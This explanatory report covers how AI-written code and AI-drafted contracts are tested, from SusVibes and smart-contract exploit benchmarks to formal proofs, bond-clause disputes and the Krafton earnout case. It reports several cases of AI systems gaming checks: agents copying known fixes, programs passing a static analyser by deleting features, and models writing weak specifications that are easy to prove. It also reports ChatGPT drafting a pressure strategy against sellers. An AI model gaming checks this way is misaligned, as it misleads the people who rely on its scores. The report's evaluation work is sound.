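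Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later presented a revised SusVibes with 186 tasks. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard based on the benchmark. The September results below come from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), and the November result comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

| Published | Model (agent software) | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
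|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, revised academic version | Claude 4 Sonnet (SWE-agent) | 57% | 11.8% | 21% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Claude Code) | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

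The best agents now produce working and secure code about three times as often as Claude 4 Sonnet did, although some of the difference may come from changes in the scoring. Still, more than half of Fable 5.1's solutions that passed the functional tests contained the flaw that the task was built around, so anyone relying on those tests alone would have accepted them.

Endor Labs sells tools for securing code, so it gains when AI-written code looks dangerous. But academic researchers have found a similar gap between how often AI-written code works and how often it is also secure. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), the OpenCode agent, using GPT-5.4, produced working solutions for 93% of the SusVibes tasks and working, secure ones for 28%. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reported early scores of 62.6% and 17.3% for the same model with different agent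 software. The totals differ widely, but nearly the same share of working solutions were secure, at 31% and 28%.

### What the scores leave out

The repairs behind the SusVibes tasks are public, so a model may have seen one in training, or an agent may find it in the project's history. Endor Labs therefore looks for signs of copying and counts a copied solution as a failure. It counted 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions as copied, which probably explains most of the fall in that model's working score.

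This harsh rule reduced Opus 5's working score from 92.2% to 73.7% and its working-and-secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). If Endor Labs instead excluded the tasks the model had memorized, Opus 5 would score about 90% and 40%. Those scores might better estimate how the model does on code it has never seen, provided the remaining tasks are about as hard as the excluded ones.

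The security tests are imperfect too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes such tests as giving an upper bound on security, because a failed test proves that a vulnerability exists but no set of tests can cover every malicious input. An agent that passes has avoided one known mistake but may have made others. In the original version, SusVibes tasks had an average of about 69 functional tests and fewer than 4 security tests.

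Failed tests can also mislead. Endor Labs found a few tasks whose security tests demand details that hardly anyone would guess independently, so a secure solution could fail. It leaves these tasks out of the scores. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* also reports that the company had to re-score earlier results after finding copying it had missed and errors in the security scoring, but the overall gap remained.

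SusVibes includes only features that programmers had first written insecurely, so by design the original human versions would score 100% for working code and 0% for security. It therefore cannot show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. Because the tasks come from places where it is easy to make a security mistake, Fable 5.1's 36.9% also does not mean that 63% of the features it writes in ordinary use are broken or insecure.

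The gap is much smaller on other tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 tasks. The agent produced working code in 94.2% of attempts and code that was both working and secure in 86.7%. When the researchers also asked for secure code, the second figure rose only to 87.9%, because more of the code was secure but less of it worked. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same trade-off on SusVibes, where hints about the type of weakness to avoid raised the secure score by only about 3 percentage points, while the working score fell by as much as 7.

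BaxBench, an older benchmark, shows why it matters which percentage a researcher reports. It has 392 tasks, according to *MACGen* (2026), made by combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. In each task a model writes the server side of a web application from scratch, and the testers then run functional tests and launch prepared attacks against the running program. In October, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reported results for the 28 scenarios in one framework:

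| Instructions to the model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Security requirements from a database | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| A reminder written to match the tests | 27 | 23 | 85% |

With the database, five fewer programs worked, and the number that were both working and secure rose by one, which could easily be chance. The database seems to help a great deal only if one looks at the last column alone. The reminder written to match the tests did better, but to write one, a developer would have to know in advance which attacks were coming.

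Functional quality has probably improved faster than security because it is easier to check. An agent can run its program, see that a button does nothing and try again. A missing security check causes no such visible failure. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 149 papers on AI and code, warns that benchmarks based on functional tests often hide exploitable code. A developer who chooses models by those benchmarks may not notice that security has lagged.

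### When broken code counts as secure

Running attacks takes effort, so many researchers have instead used a *static analyser*, which reads code without running it and looks for patterns that often indicate a flaw. It can check thousands of programs quickly, but it does not check whether they work.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) examines three methods meant to make models write safer code. One, PromSec, has a model write a program, runs an analyser on it, repairs whatever the analyser flags and uses the repaired version to improve the model's instructions. It repeats this until the warnings stop or it reaches a limit. The researchers gave the output of all three methods to CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, and to the language model GPT-4o. They also ran tests that checked both function and security.

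| Method | CodeQL rated it secure | GPT-4o rated it secure | Passed functional and security tests | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 20.6% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs secure, but 60% did not work, so at least 58.5% were rated secure and did not work. For example, a carelessly written program that looks up customers by name can let an attacker hide a database command in the name. Deleting the lookup removes both the flaw and the feature, and an analyser that searches for dangerous lookups will then find nothing wrong.

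The researchers then changed the comments in the instructions to recommend bad practice, such as turning off the checks on users' input. CodeQL's rating of PromSec rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, while the share of programs that passed both kinds of test fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. Training a model on a score like CodeQL's could teach it to delete features.

These figures are approximate. A stricter count, which also required approval from CodeQL, GPT-4o and another analyser, gives 15.5% for PromSec. This is higher than the looser count, even though adding conditions cannot increase the number of programs that meet them. The models were also old and weak by current standards. PromSec used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a modern model would break far fewer programs. But neither problem comes close to explaining the difference between 13.3% and 98.5%, and the analyser's blind spot does not depend on who wrote the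 code.

GPT-4o came much closer to the test results than CodeQL did, though it was still too generous. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which has 450 tasks in seven programming languages, uses neither kind of judge. It runs security tests against the live program, because language models can be fooled and static analysers match patterns instead of observing behaviour. Static analysers are still useful for pointing a reviewer to suspicious lines, but a lack of warnings does not prove that code is secure.

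### Attacks scored in money

*Smart contracts* are programs that hold and transfer digital money on a blockchain. Most are not legal contracts. They are convenient for testing because a computer can immediately tell whether an attacker ended up with more money.

In December 2025, Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the testers set up a private copy of the blockchain as it was before the attack and give an AI agent some simulated currency. The agent writes an attack, and the testers run it on the copy and compare the agent's balance before and after. The attack counts as a success if the agent gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's main currency, a threshold that excludes trivial profits. The testers then convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

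This method needs no expert to decide how serious a flaw is, and an agent cannot score by plausibly describing an attack that would not work. The largest amount taken also sets a minimum for the worst-case loss. If three agents attack the same contract and take nothing, $2,000 and $90,000, the worst-case loss is at least $90,000, and a better attacker might take more.

Scoring attacks by the money they earn misses some kinds of harm. A flaw that permanently locks customers' savings in a contract may earn an attacker nothing, and so score zero. A few contracts that hold a lot of money can also dominate the dollar total, so it helps to report how often attacks succeed as well.

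EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests AI agents separately on finding, repairing and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. In the exploit test, the scoring software replays the agent's transactions and checks what happened to the funds. In the repair test, the agent has to block a known attack while keeping the contract's normal functions working, so it cannot pass by deleting the vulnerable feature.

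The finding test is harder to score. The testers compare the agent's report with flaws that human auditors had already found and calculate the agent's *recall*, the share of those flaws it caught. The agent gets no credit for finding a real flaw the auditors missed, because the testers can't reliably tell it from a false alarm.

People wrote most of the contracts in these benchmarks, so the scores measure how well AI attacks and reviews code and are weak evidence of how well it writes code. But a developer could use the same test setup on an AI-written contract. Several strong agents could try to steal the funds from a private copy before any customer deposits money in the real one. Even if they all fail, a stronger attacker may still succeed.

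### Proving that no input works

Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to most programs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years.

*Formal verification* is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. The statement to prove often has this form:

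for every input *x*, if *P(x)* is true, then *Q(x, f(x))* is true.

Here *f(x)* is what the program does with *x*, *P* is what is assumed about the input, and *Q* is what the program must then do. Take a function that fetches item *i* from a list of *n* items, numbered from 0. *P* might be that the list really has *n* items. *Q* might be that the function returns item *i* if 0 ≤ *i* < *n*, and otherwise reports an error without reading anything. A function that meets this specification never makes the mistake of reading memory beyond the end of the list, which attackers have often exploited.

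To prove this, someone has to describe mathematically how the programming language behaves, state the theorem and write out every step of the argument. A program called a *proof checker* then checks that each step follows from the previous ones. This makes formal verification well suited to language models. A model may try a thousand bad proofs, and the checker will reject them all. Users do not have to trust the model's reasoning, but they do have to read the theorem, because the checker does not check whether it is the theorem they need.

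The guarantee also depends on the compiler translating the code correctly and the processor working as its manual describes, which users have to assume unless someone has verified those parts too. If *P* is false, for example because another part of the system passes in a list shorter than its stated length, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the result.

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving code correct was the expert labor required. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, working with Anthropic's partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it found, because a property can't be proved for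 code that violates it.

The proofs cover less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" might suggest. For a library that supports RISC-V chips, for example, Claude proved that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than running the same programs a million times. But the proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that use the library in other ways. It also does not cover race conditions, because the test programs were single-threaded, doing one thing at a time. Nor does proving that a program cannot crash show that it keeps customers' data private.

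### Correct code with a missing requirement

A proof can be flawless and still leave out the property that matters. Suppose a company asks for a function that lets customers view their invoices online. The specification is that, for every existing invoice number, the function returns the invoice with that number. A model writes this:

```python
def get_invoice(user, number):
    return invoices[number]
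```

The function meets the specification, and a model could easily prove that it does. It would also pass functional tests in which customers ask for their own invoices. But the function never uses `user`, so any customer can read someone else's invoice by changing the number.

A better specification would be that the function returns the invoice if it belongs to the user and replies "not found" in every other case. If the function replied "access denied" for other people's invoices and "not found" for invoice numbers that don't exist, an outsider could learn which numbers are in use.

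Even this version could leak information in the way that the Django password function did. A specification that covers only the function's replies permits any response time. To rule out a timing leak, the specification has to compare two runs of the program:

*T(x, s₁)* = *T(x, s₂)* for every request *x* and every pair of secrets *s₁* and *s₂*.

*T* is the response time, and the secrets might be two versions of the customer database, one with a particular username and one without it. If the times are always equal, an attacker learns nothing from them. Proving that the times are equal is harder than proving that the replies are right, because the time depends on processor details that most mathematical models of a program leave out.

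Models can write specifications as well as code, but a model that also has to produce the proof may write a weak specification because it is easier to satisfy. Someone other than the author of the code should therefore review the specification with a hostile reader in mind. The reviewer can test it on programs that are known to be bad. If a model can prove that the first version of `get_invoice` meets the specification, the specification is too weak. SusVibes uses a similar check, requiring the old vulnerable code to fail its security tests. This method catches only mistakes that the reviewer has already thought of, so it helps to draw the bad programs from real vulnerabilities.

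## How opponents exploit the wording of contracts

Drafters can't test a contract by running it on thousands of inputs, as programmers can with a program before releasing it. The contract's first serious test may come years later, in a dispute where one side is paying lawyers to find a meaning the drafters never considered.

### The pari passu clause

*Pari passu* is Latin for "with equal step". Argentina's government bonds promised to rank "pari passu in right of payment" with the country's other foreign debts of the same class. Scott and colleagues report that lawyers in the bond market did not know where the clause came from. Some guessed that a drafter had copied it from company bonds, where equal rank has a clear meaning. When a company goes bankrupt, creditors of the same rank share its assets in proportion to their claims. A country cannot go into liquidation, so it was unclear what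 the promise added. Lawyers thought the clause was harmless and not worth deleting.

Argentina defaulted in 2001 and later offered its creditors new bonds worth much less than the old ones. Most accepted. A minority, known as *holdouts*, refused and demanded full payment. The dispute came down to two readings of the clause:

- **Equal rank.** Argentina must not give other debts a higher legal status than these bonds, but it may pay one group of creditors and not another.
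- **Equal payment.** Whenever Argentina pays the holders of the new bonds, it must also pay the holdouts their proportionate share.

Suppose Argentina owes $50 million of interest on the new bonds this month, and the holdouts have overdue claims of $1 billion. On the first reading, Argentina can pay the $50 million and ignore the holdouts. On the second, as the New York courts applied it, Argentina can pay the new bondholders the full $50 million only if it also pays the holdouts the full $1 billion.

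The holdouts also asked the court to block payments to the other bondholders until the holdouts got their share. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017) explain in *Variation in Boilerplate* that an order to pay is largely meaningless against a government, because creditors can seldom seize its property. But if the court blocked the other payments, Argentina would have to pay the holdouts or default on everyone.

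A Brussels appeal court had accepted a similar argument in September 2000. On 7 December 2011 a federal court in New York adopted the equal-payment reading, and issued a further order on 23 February 2012. The federal appeals court upheld the decision later that year, although most people in the market thought the reading was wrong. Argentina settled with the main holdouts for billions of dollars in 2016.

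Market participants did not agree on a revised clause until 2013–14, more than 13 years after the Brussels ruling. Mexico's 2015 bonds, for example, state that the clause does not require Mexico to pay its creditors ratably (in proportion).

### Seventeen kinds of landmine

Scott and colleagues wanted to know whether the pari passu clause was an isolated case. For about a decade they followed debt negotiations in countries such as Greece, Ukraine and Zambia, and recorded the landmines that came up. They found 17 kinds, then looked for them in 100 randomly chosen government bonds from 2020 to 2022. Every bond had at least one, and the average was nine. They also checked 75 bonds from 1990 to 1995, when the modern market was starting.

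They sorted the landmines into four classes by probable origin. Three are *historical holdovers*, which lawyers copied from company bonds or older loans when they wrote the first modern contracts. Eight are *subversive accretions*, which favour the borrowing government. Three are *periodic errors*, slips that mostly help aggressive creditors. The last three are *innovation errors*, which appear when lawyers have introduced a new clause but not yet settled its wording.

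| Wording | Class | 1990–95 | 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pari passu clause | Historical holdover | 99% | 100% |
| Promise not to pledge assets to other creditors, copied from company bonds | Historical holdover | 76% | 85% |
| Government may correct "manifest errors" without the investors' trustee | Subversive accretion | 20% | 67% |
| Some government property stays immune from seizure | Subversive accretion | 28% | 55% |
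| Borrower's own law decides whether it validly authorized the bond | Subversive accretion | 8% | 34% |
| Default on almost any other debt counts as default on the bond | Periodic error | 26% | 11% |
| Promise not to pledge assets covers too many kinds of debt | Periodic error | 31% | 3% |

The "manifest error" clause normally lets a trustee, who acts for the investors, agree to fix obvious mistakes in the contract. Zambia's 2012 bond gave this power to the government and its paying agent, and extended it to any change that, in the government's "sole opinion", did not materially harm investors. Under a literal reading, the government could lower the interest rate and declare the change harmless. Ukraine used the normal version from 2002 until early 2014. By 2018, after Russia's first invasion, Ukraine's contracts relied on the government's opinion instead of the trustee's.

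The periodic errors are different because neither side negotiating the bond would want them. If default on any public debt counts as default on the bond, a dispute over one firefighter's unpaid salary could in theory let investors demand early repayment of billions. Only creditors who buy the bonds later and want to obstruct a rescue are likely to gain.

Uruguay's bonds contain an innovation error in the clause that lets a majority of investors withdraw a demand for early repayment. The clause is meant to let the majority negotiate with a country that has run out of money. But its wording allows an opponent to argue that the majority can't withdraw the demand until the country cures the default, which the country can't do without money.

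The 31 specialists Scott and colleagues interviewed often distinguished between a small group of experts, who also handle defaults, and a larger group of lawyers who only issue new bonds. One veteran described pointing out an error to a young lawyer on the other side, who was "too petrified" to change the standard form, so the error stayed in. Scott and colleagues conclude that novices create most of the errors, while experts working for governments remove the ones that hurt their clients and add or keep wording that helps them.

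The figures mostly fit this account. Periodic errors became rarer, while seven of the eight subversive accretions became more common, and five of those increases were statistically significant. Bonds from poorer countries, which have more reason to think about default, averaged 3.0 subversive accretions, compared with 1.6 for bonds from richer countries. But the interviewees denied that government lawyers planted such wording. One said the most they had seen was a lawyer not fighting hard to correct language that helped a client. Subversive accretions also include mistakes that experts may have left alone, so their growth does not show how much of the wording was deliberate.

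The 100% figure for pari passu appears to include every version of the clause, even those like Mexico's that rule out the reading used against Argentina. It shows that lawyers still include a promise few of them can explain, but not that every country faces the same risk.

### Whether bad terms die out

The conventional view among economists is that standard terms survive because they work. On this view, competition between contracts leads parties to abandon harmful wording, and the terms that remain are close to the best available. Several of the interviewed lawyers defended a practical version of this, saying that defaults are rare, governments repay mainly to protect their reputations, and sensible judges will usually reach the right result. A landmine would also be fair to investors who knew about it and paid less for the bond.

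This view is hard to reconcile with the history of the pari passu clause, which survived unchanged long after everyone knew the danger. Scott and colleagues also report a test of whether investors had already taken landmines into account. One of them had co-written *Financial Times* articles about landmines in the bonds of countries in distress, and bond prices moved significantly after every article. That suggests investors had not noticed the wording, but the results are preliminary and their paper gives no details.

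Competition seems to remove some bad terms. The share of bonds containing the overbroad promise not to pledge assets fell from 31% to 3%, probably because the promise endangered governments, whose lawyers were present and knew what to look for. Investors have weaker protection while the contract is being written, because the banks that sell the bonds represent investors in name but hold the bonds only briefly and mainly want to complete the sale.

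In *Contract Hazards*, Choi, Gulati and Scott (2025) extend the argument beyond government bonds, using more than 200 interviews and data from several markets. They find landmines wherever deals rely on standard terms, but lawyers remove them more readily from contracts for company mergers, which nobody resells. Investors in bonds and large corporate loans want to resell quickly, and unfamiliar wording makes that harder, even when the wording is better. The shortage of experts is therefore only part of the explanation, because even an expert who spots a landmine may be unable to remove it from a contract that has to look like all the others.

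A language model that perfectly reproduced the market-standard wording would also reproduce any flaws in it that opponents could exploit. A reviewer who checked the draft against earlier deals would find nothing unusual.

### How courts read disputed wording

Courts in New York and Delaware, where many large commercial disputes end up, usually start with a contract's *plain meaning*. If the words are clear, the court applies them without asking what either side privately intended. Judges look up undefined words in dictionaries, and a few have tried using language models. Judges also assume that each word adds meaning.

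If the words can reasonably bear two meanings, the court turns to *context*, such as the negotiations, the purpose of the deal and the customs of the trade. English judges consider context from the start, which matters here because English law governs 54% of the recent bonds that Scott and colleagues examined. If doubt remains, a court may read the clause *against the drafter*, because whoever chose the words could have made them clearer. This rule is most useful in insurance and consumer contracts, where one side writes all the terms. Courts are more reluctant to use it when both sides had lawyers.

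Government bonds, for example, include a waiver of immunity from lawsuits, because foreign courts generally cannot hear investors' claims against a government that has kept its immunity. Barbados's 2020 contract waived immunity "to the full extent permitted by applicable law" but did not specify whose law. Suppose a government with this clause defaults, its parliament forbids the waiver, and an investor sues in New York.

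| Rule | Argument | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | The government's own law applies to it, and that law no longer permits the waiver | Government |
| Context | Investors would not accept a waiver that the borrower could cancel, so the phrase must mean the law of the court hearing the case | Investor |
| Against the drafter | The phrase is unclear, and the government's lawyers added it | Investor |

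A real case would be less tidy, because each side would argue that the plain meaning favours it. It can also be hard to say who drafted the wording. In bond deals, the bank's lawyers usually supply the standard form and the government's lawyers propose changes, so the last rule gives a clearer answer for an added phrase than for a clause from the original form.

Judges also have limited power under contract law to protect a party from its own wording. A party to a commercial contract can usually rely on clear words even when the result is harsh, whereas tax law has anti-avoidance rules aimed at people who follow the wording of a law but defeat its purpose.

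Some countries' bonds said only that they would "rank equally", while Argentina's referred to rank "in right of payment". The courts in Argentina's case gave great weight to this difference, presuming that the extra words were there for a reason. In a 2017 study, Choi and colleagues tested that presumption on 691 bond offerings made under foreign law between June 2011 and December 2016. If drafters had chosen the different versions on purpose, they should have kept them or found new ways to express the differences. Instead, borrowers slowly returned to a single version. The researchers conclude that the differences were probably accidents of copying. Their evidence is good but not conclusive, because the ruling gave every borrower a new reason to prefer the safest wording, whatever its lawyers had originally meant.

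In December 2016 the judge who had ruled against Argentina said that the injunction was based on the country's misbehaviour towards its creditors and the court as well as on the wording of the clause. Anyone who had studied the clause alone would have misjudged the risk to a better-behaved country whose contracts had the same wording.

### Why some ambiguity is worth keeping

A cautious drafter might respond by trying to remove every ambiguity, but this can cost more than it saves. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, set out the trade-off in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation* (2005). In simplified form:

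total cost = *D* + *p* × (*L* + *E*)

*D* is the cost of negotiating and drafting, *p* is the probability of litigation, *L* is the cost of litigating, and *E* is the expected cost of a wrong decision. Spending more on negotiating and drafting should reduce *p* and may also make a wrong decision less likely.

Suppose a supplier could promise either to use "reasonable efforts" to deliver on time or to carry out a detailed list of duties. If the supplier and the buyer end up in court, litigation will cost them $300,000, and the risk of a wrong decision will cost another $100,000.

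| Wording | Drafting cost | Chance of litigation | Expected cost of litigation and error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable efforts" | $5,000 | 4% | $16,000 | $21,000 |
| Detailed list | $40,000 | 1% | $4,000 | $44,000 |

The vague promise is cheaper by $23,000 overall. The detailed list costs an extra $35,000 and cuts the chance of litigation by three percentage points, so it pays for itself only if litigation and error would together cost more than about $1.17 million. In a bond dispute they might cost $100 million, and the list would then reduce the expected cost by $3 million.

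AI could make precise drafting worth buying more often. If a model reduced the cost of drafting the detailed version to $10,000, its total cost would fall to $14,000 and it would become the better choice. If opponents used models to search for profitable readings and raised the chance of litigation over the vague version from 4% to 10%, that version's total cost would rise to $45,000. But a model can't remove the whole drafting cost, because the parties still have to agree on every extra duty. Extra text can also contain extra mistakes, as the innovation errors in bonds show.

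Posner's formula adds up everyone's costs, but the people who pay for drafting may not pay for the dispute. A finance minister who issues a 30-year bond will probably have left office before any default. The interviewed lawyers said they would gladly bill for the time to fix bad clauses, but that their clients would not allow it.

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, give a further reason to leave some terms vague. Promises such as "best efforts" are common in business contracts, although economists had predicted that businesses would avoid them because a court cannot easily check how hard someone tried. Scott and Triantis argue that parties who use such terms are choosing who will decide what counts as performance, and when that decision will be made.

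They compare a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with one for a widget of "merchantable" quality, meaning fit for sale. A court can check the first requirement with a scale, but a seller could satisfy it with a ten-pound widget that doesn't work. Under the second contract, the judge can consider whatever turns out to matter, including weight. This makes a trial more expensive, but the parties pay for one only if a dispute arises and they don't settle. They also avoid planning for hundreds of events that will never happen.

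On this account, most contracts should contain both precise and vague terms. Precise terms suit matters that the parties understand better now than a judge will later and that events are unlikely to change, while vague terms suit obligations that depend on an unpredictable future. The parties can also make a vague term cheaper to enforce by agreeing in advance which side bears the burden of proof.

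A reviewer, human or AI, who marked a contract down for every vague phrase would therefore penalize some good drafting. Asking who will interpret the phrase is more useful. "Reasonable efforts" leaves the decision to a judge with hindsight, whereas Zambia's "sole opinion" wording gave it to one party.

### An attack planned with ChatGPT

Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, ruled on a contract after the buyer had used ChatGPT to look for a way out of it. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021. It paid $500 million and promised an *earnout*, a later payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's revenue. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so the payment would reach its limit when revenue was roughly $150 million.

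That formula gave Krafton a reason to delay the studio's games until the earnout period ended. The sellers protected themselves with a clause that kept the two founders and the studio's president, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including launch dates, as long as any of the three still worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for "Cause", which the contract defined.

In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff predicted that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared looking like a "pushover". A colleague warned him that even a justified dismissal would probably not cancel the payment. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

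Kim kept going and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote a strategy in case negotiations failed. It recommended telling fans that quality came first, preparing legal arguments, and locking down the studio's account on Steam, the online store where it sold its games. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On 1 July 2025, Krafton dismissed all three executives, saying they intended to release the game too early.

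Krafton later dropped that reason and argued that the executives had been dishonest. The founders had moved into smaller roles, and all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data shortly before their dismissal. One of the grounds for Cause was an "intentional act of fraud or dishonestly". Will corrected the last word, plainly a typo, to "dishonesty". The dispute was over "intentional". The downloads were certainly deliberate, and Krafton argued that a deliberate act was enough, even if the person didn't intend to deceive anyone.

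Vice Chancellor Will read the phrase more narrowly. Dictionaries associate dishonesty with deceit, and "intentional" had to add something to that. The other grounds on the list, such as felonies and gross misconduct, were also serious. Krafton therefore had to prove that an executive had set out to deceive it. The founders' new roles were not Cause, because the founders had been open about them. The downloads were wrong, but they were not Cause either, because the executives had made them to protect the studio's work from a takeover and had kept the data confidential.

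Krafton also relied on a duty to run the studio in the "ordinary course of business", which it said required the founders to keep leading game development. The phrase is vague, so Will looked at how the studio had operated and found that the founders had already let other people lead an earlier *Subnautica* game. Scott and Triantis describe this process, in which a judge uses later evidence to decide what a vague term means.

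Krafton's most inventive argument concerned a ban on actions that might let an executive claim constructive dismissal, which means the employer in effect forced the person out. The founders had cut their own pay and duties, and Krafton said this broke the ban. Will called this reading commercially unreasonable, because the founders could not create a claim by voluntarily changing their jobs.

On 16 March 2026 the court enforced the contract. It reinstated Gill, restored his control over the game's release, and extended the earnout period by 258 days to make up for the lost time. This was easier because both sides had agreed in the contract that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach. Will left the decision on whether Krafton owed damages over the earnout to a later stage.

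AI helped attack this contract, but nothing suggests that AI drafted it. The parties signed it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case is also weak evidence of how well AI can find loopholes. ChatGPT's first answer about the earnout was discouraging, and the plan it wrote afterwards relied mainly on pressure and on control of the Steam account. Kim admitted deleting some relevant conversations, so the court did not see all of ChatGPT's output.

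The later stage never took place. Krafton announced on 1 July 2026 that the parties had settled, but it did not disclose the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). According to Gill, who is leaving, Krafton will pay bonuses in three annual instalments to everyone at the studio, including people who joined after the sale (The Next Web, 2026, *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses*). *Subnautica 2* had gone on sale in May, nine months later than the studio had planned, and had sold more than four million copies.

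## Judging AI-drafted contracts by predicting a later ruling

A client who receives an AI-drafted contract would like to know how a court will read it in a later dispute. A reviewer can't wait for that ruling, so they need a substitute. Most tests of AI drafting use a checklist, but some legal scholars have asked whether language models can interpret contracts well enough to help a court. A model that could might also help a reviewer predict a ruling.

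### What drafting benchmarks score

In September 2025 LegalBenchmarks.ai compared 13 AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers who had ten years' experience on average. Practising lawyers contributed 30 drafting tasks. Automated graders and expert reviewers judged the drafts, counting one as reliable if it was factually accurate and legally adequate. According to LawNext, the human lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time and the AI tools averaged 57%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 73.3% and the best lawyer reached 70%, a difference of one draft if both attempted all 30 tasks.

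A proofreader could have caught many of the mistakes. One lawyer wrote a 9% penalty where the task called for 10%, and every AI tool failed to copy a company's full details from a screenshot. The comparison came closest to a future dispute in its high-risk tasks, where graders counted warnings of legal risk. Such warnings appeared in 83% of outputs from specialized legal tools, 55% from general tools, and none from the lawyers. One task involved a penalty clause that might be unenforceable in New York, as the party facing the penalty would argue. But the client learns from a warning only that a clause might fail, and nobody in the study argued that the clause was unenforceable or ruled on the question.

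Narayanan and Singh (2026) ran a much larger test in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They asked four small, cheap models for clauses in 22 categories, such as indemnity and termination. Each request targeted one of 34 ways a clause can fail and came in three versions, for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The models produced nearly 9,000 clauses.

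Three models then acted as judges. Each gave every clause a score from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to cause litigation) on nine dimensions, including legal soundness, completeness and the allocation of risk. The judges ranked one another's assessments anonymously, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. The clause's final score was its worst score on any dimension:

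final score = max(*s₁*, *s₂*, …, *s₉*)

A clause with eight scores of 1 and one 4 therefore gets a 4, although its average is 1.3. Using the highest score suits contracts because good grammar does not make up for an unenforceable promise.

| Model | Ready to use (1) | Problematic or worse (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
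| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Only seven clauses scored a 5. The models did worst on consumer contracts, where 27% of clauses scored a 4, often because they shifted too much risk onto the customer. A typical fault was a cap on the provider's liability with no exception for fraud.

Taking the worst of nine scores means that a single mistaken low score can determine the result. If a judge wrongly gave a sound clause a 4 just 2% of the time on each dimension, and these mistakes were independent, about 17% of sound clauses would end up with a 4. Narayanan and Singh planned to manually review roughly 10% of the outputs but left studies of agreement between raters to future work.

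One of the nine dimensions covers edge cases and adversarial pressure, and the models did poorly on it. But the judges scored it by reading the clause, without an opponent who stood to gain a particular sum. The study also isn't tied to any one legal system, as a real ruling always is. Its final score is the worst of nine general impressions, which may be far from the worst outcome a motivated opponent could get from a court.

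Other tests have similar limits. LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (2026), from a company that sells contract-review software, uses a model to judge which of two reviews is better. *Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models* describes a small study in which models competed in simulated negotiations, so it includes an opponent, but only before the parties sign. Even ordinary performance data are scarce, and Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* that little information exists about widely marketed legal AI tools.

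### What counts as the right answer

To score an interpretation, a researcher has to decide whether it should match what the parties meant, how ordinary readers would understand the words, or what a court would decide. These can differ. For example, a model that perfectly captured the bond market's understanding of the pari passu clause would have mispredicted the New York ruling against Argentina.

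Two American law professors, Arbel and Hoffman (2024), proposed in *Generative Interpretation* that courts use language models to estimate what contracts mean. They gave models the agreements from well-known contract cases and argued that the models could find the ordinary meaning of words, measure ambiguity and fill gaps.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, replied that the proposal treats persuasive output as proof of a principled process. They also argued that no experiment could show whether the method gives correct results, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Researchers can check a model's arithmetic against the right answer, but if a model and a judge disagree about a contract, it isn't clear which is wrong.

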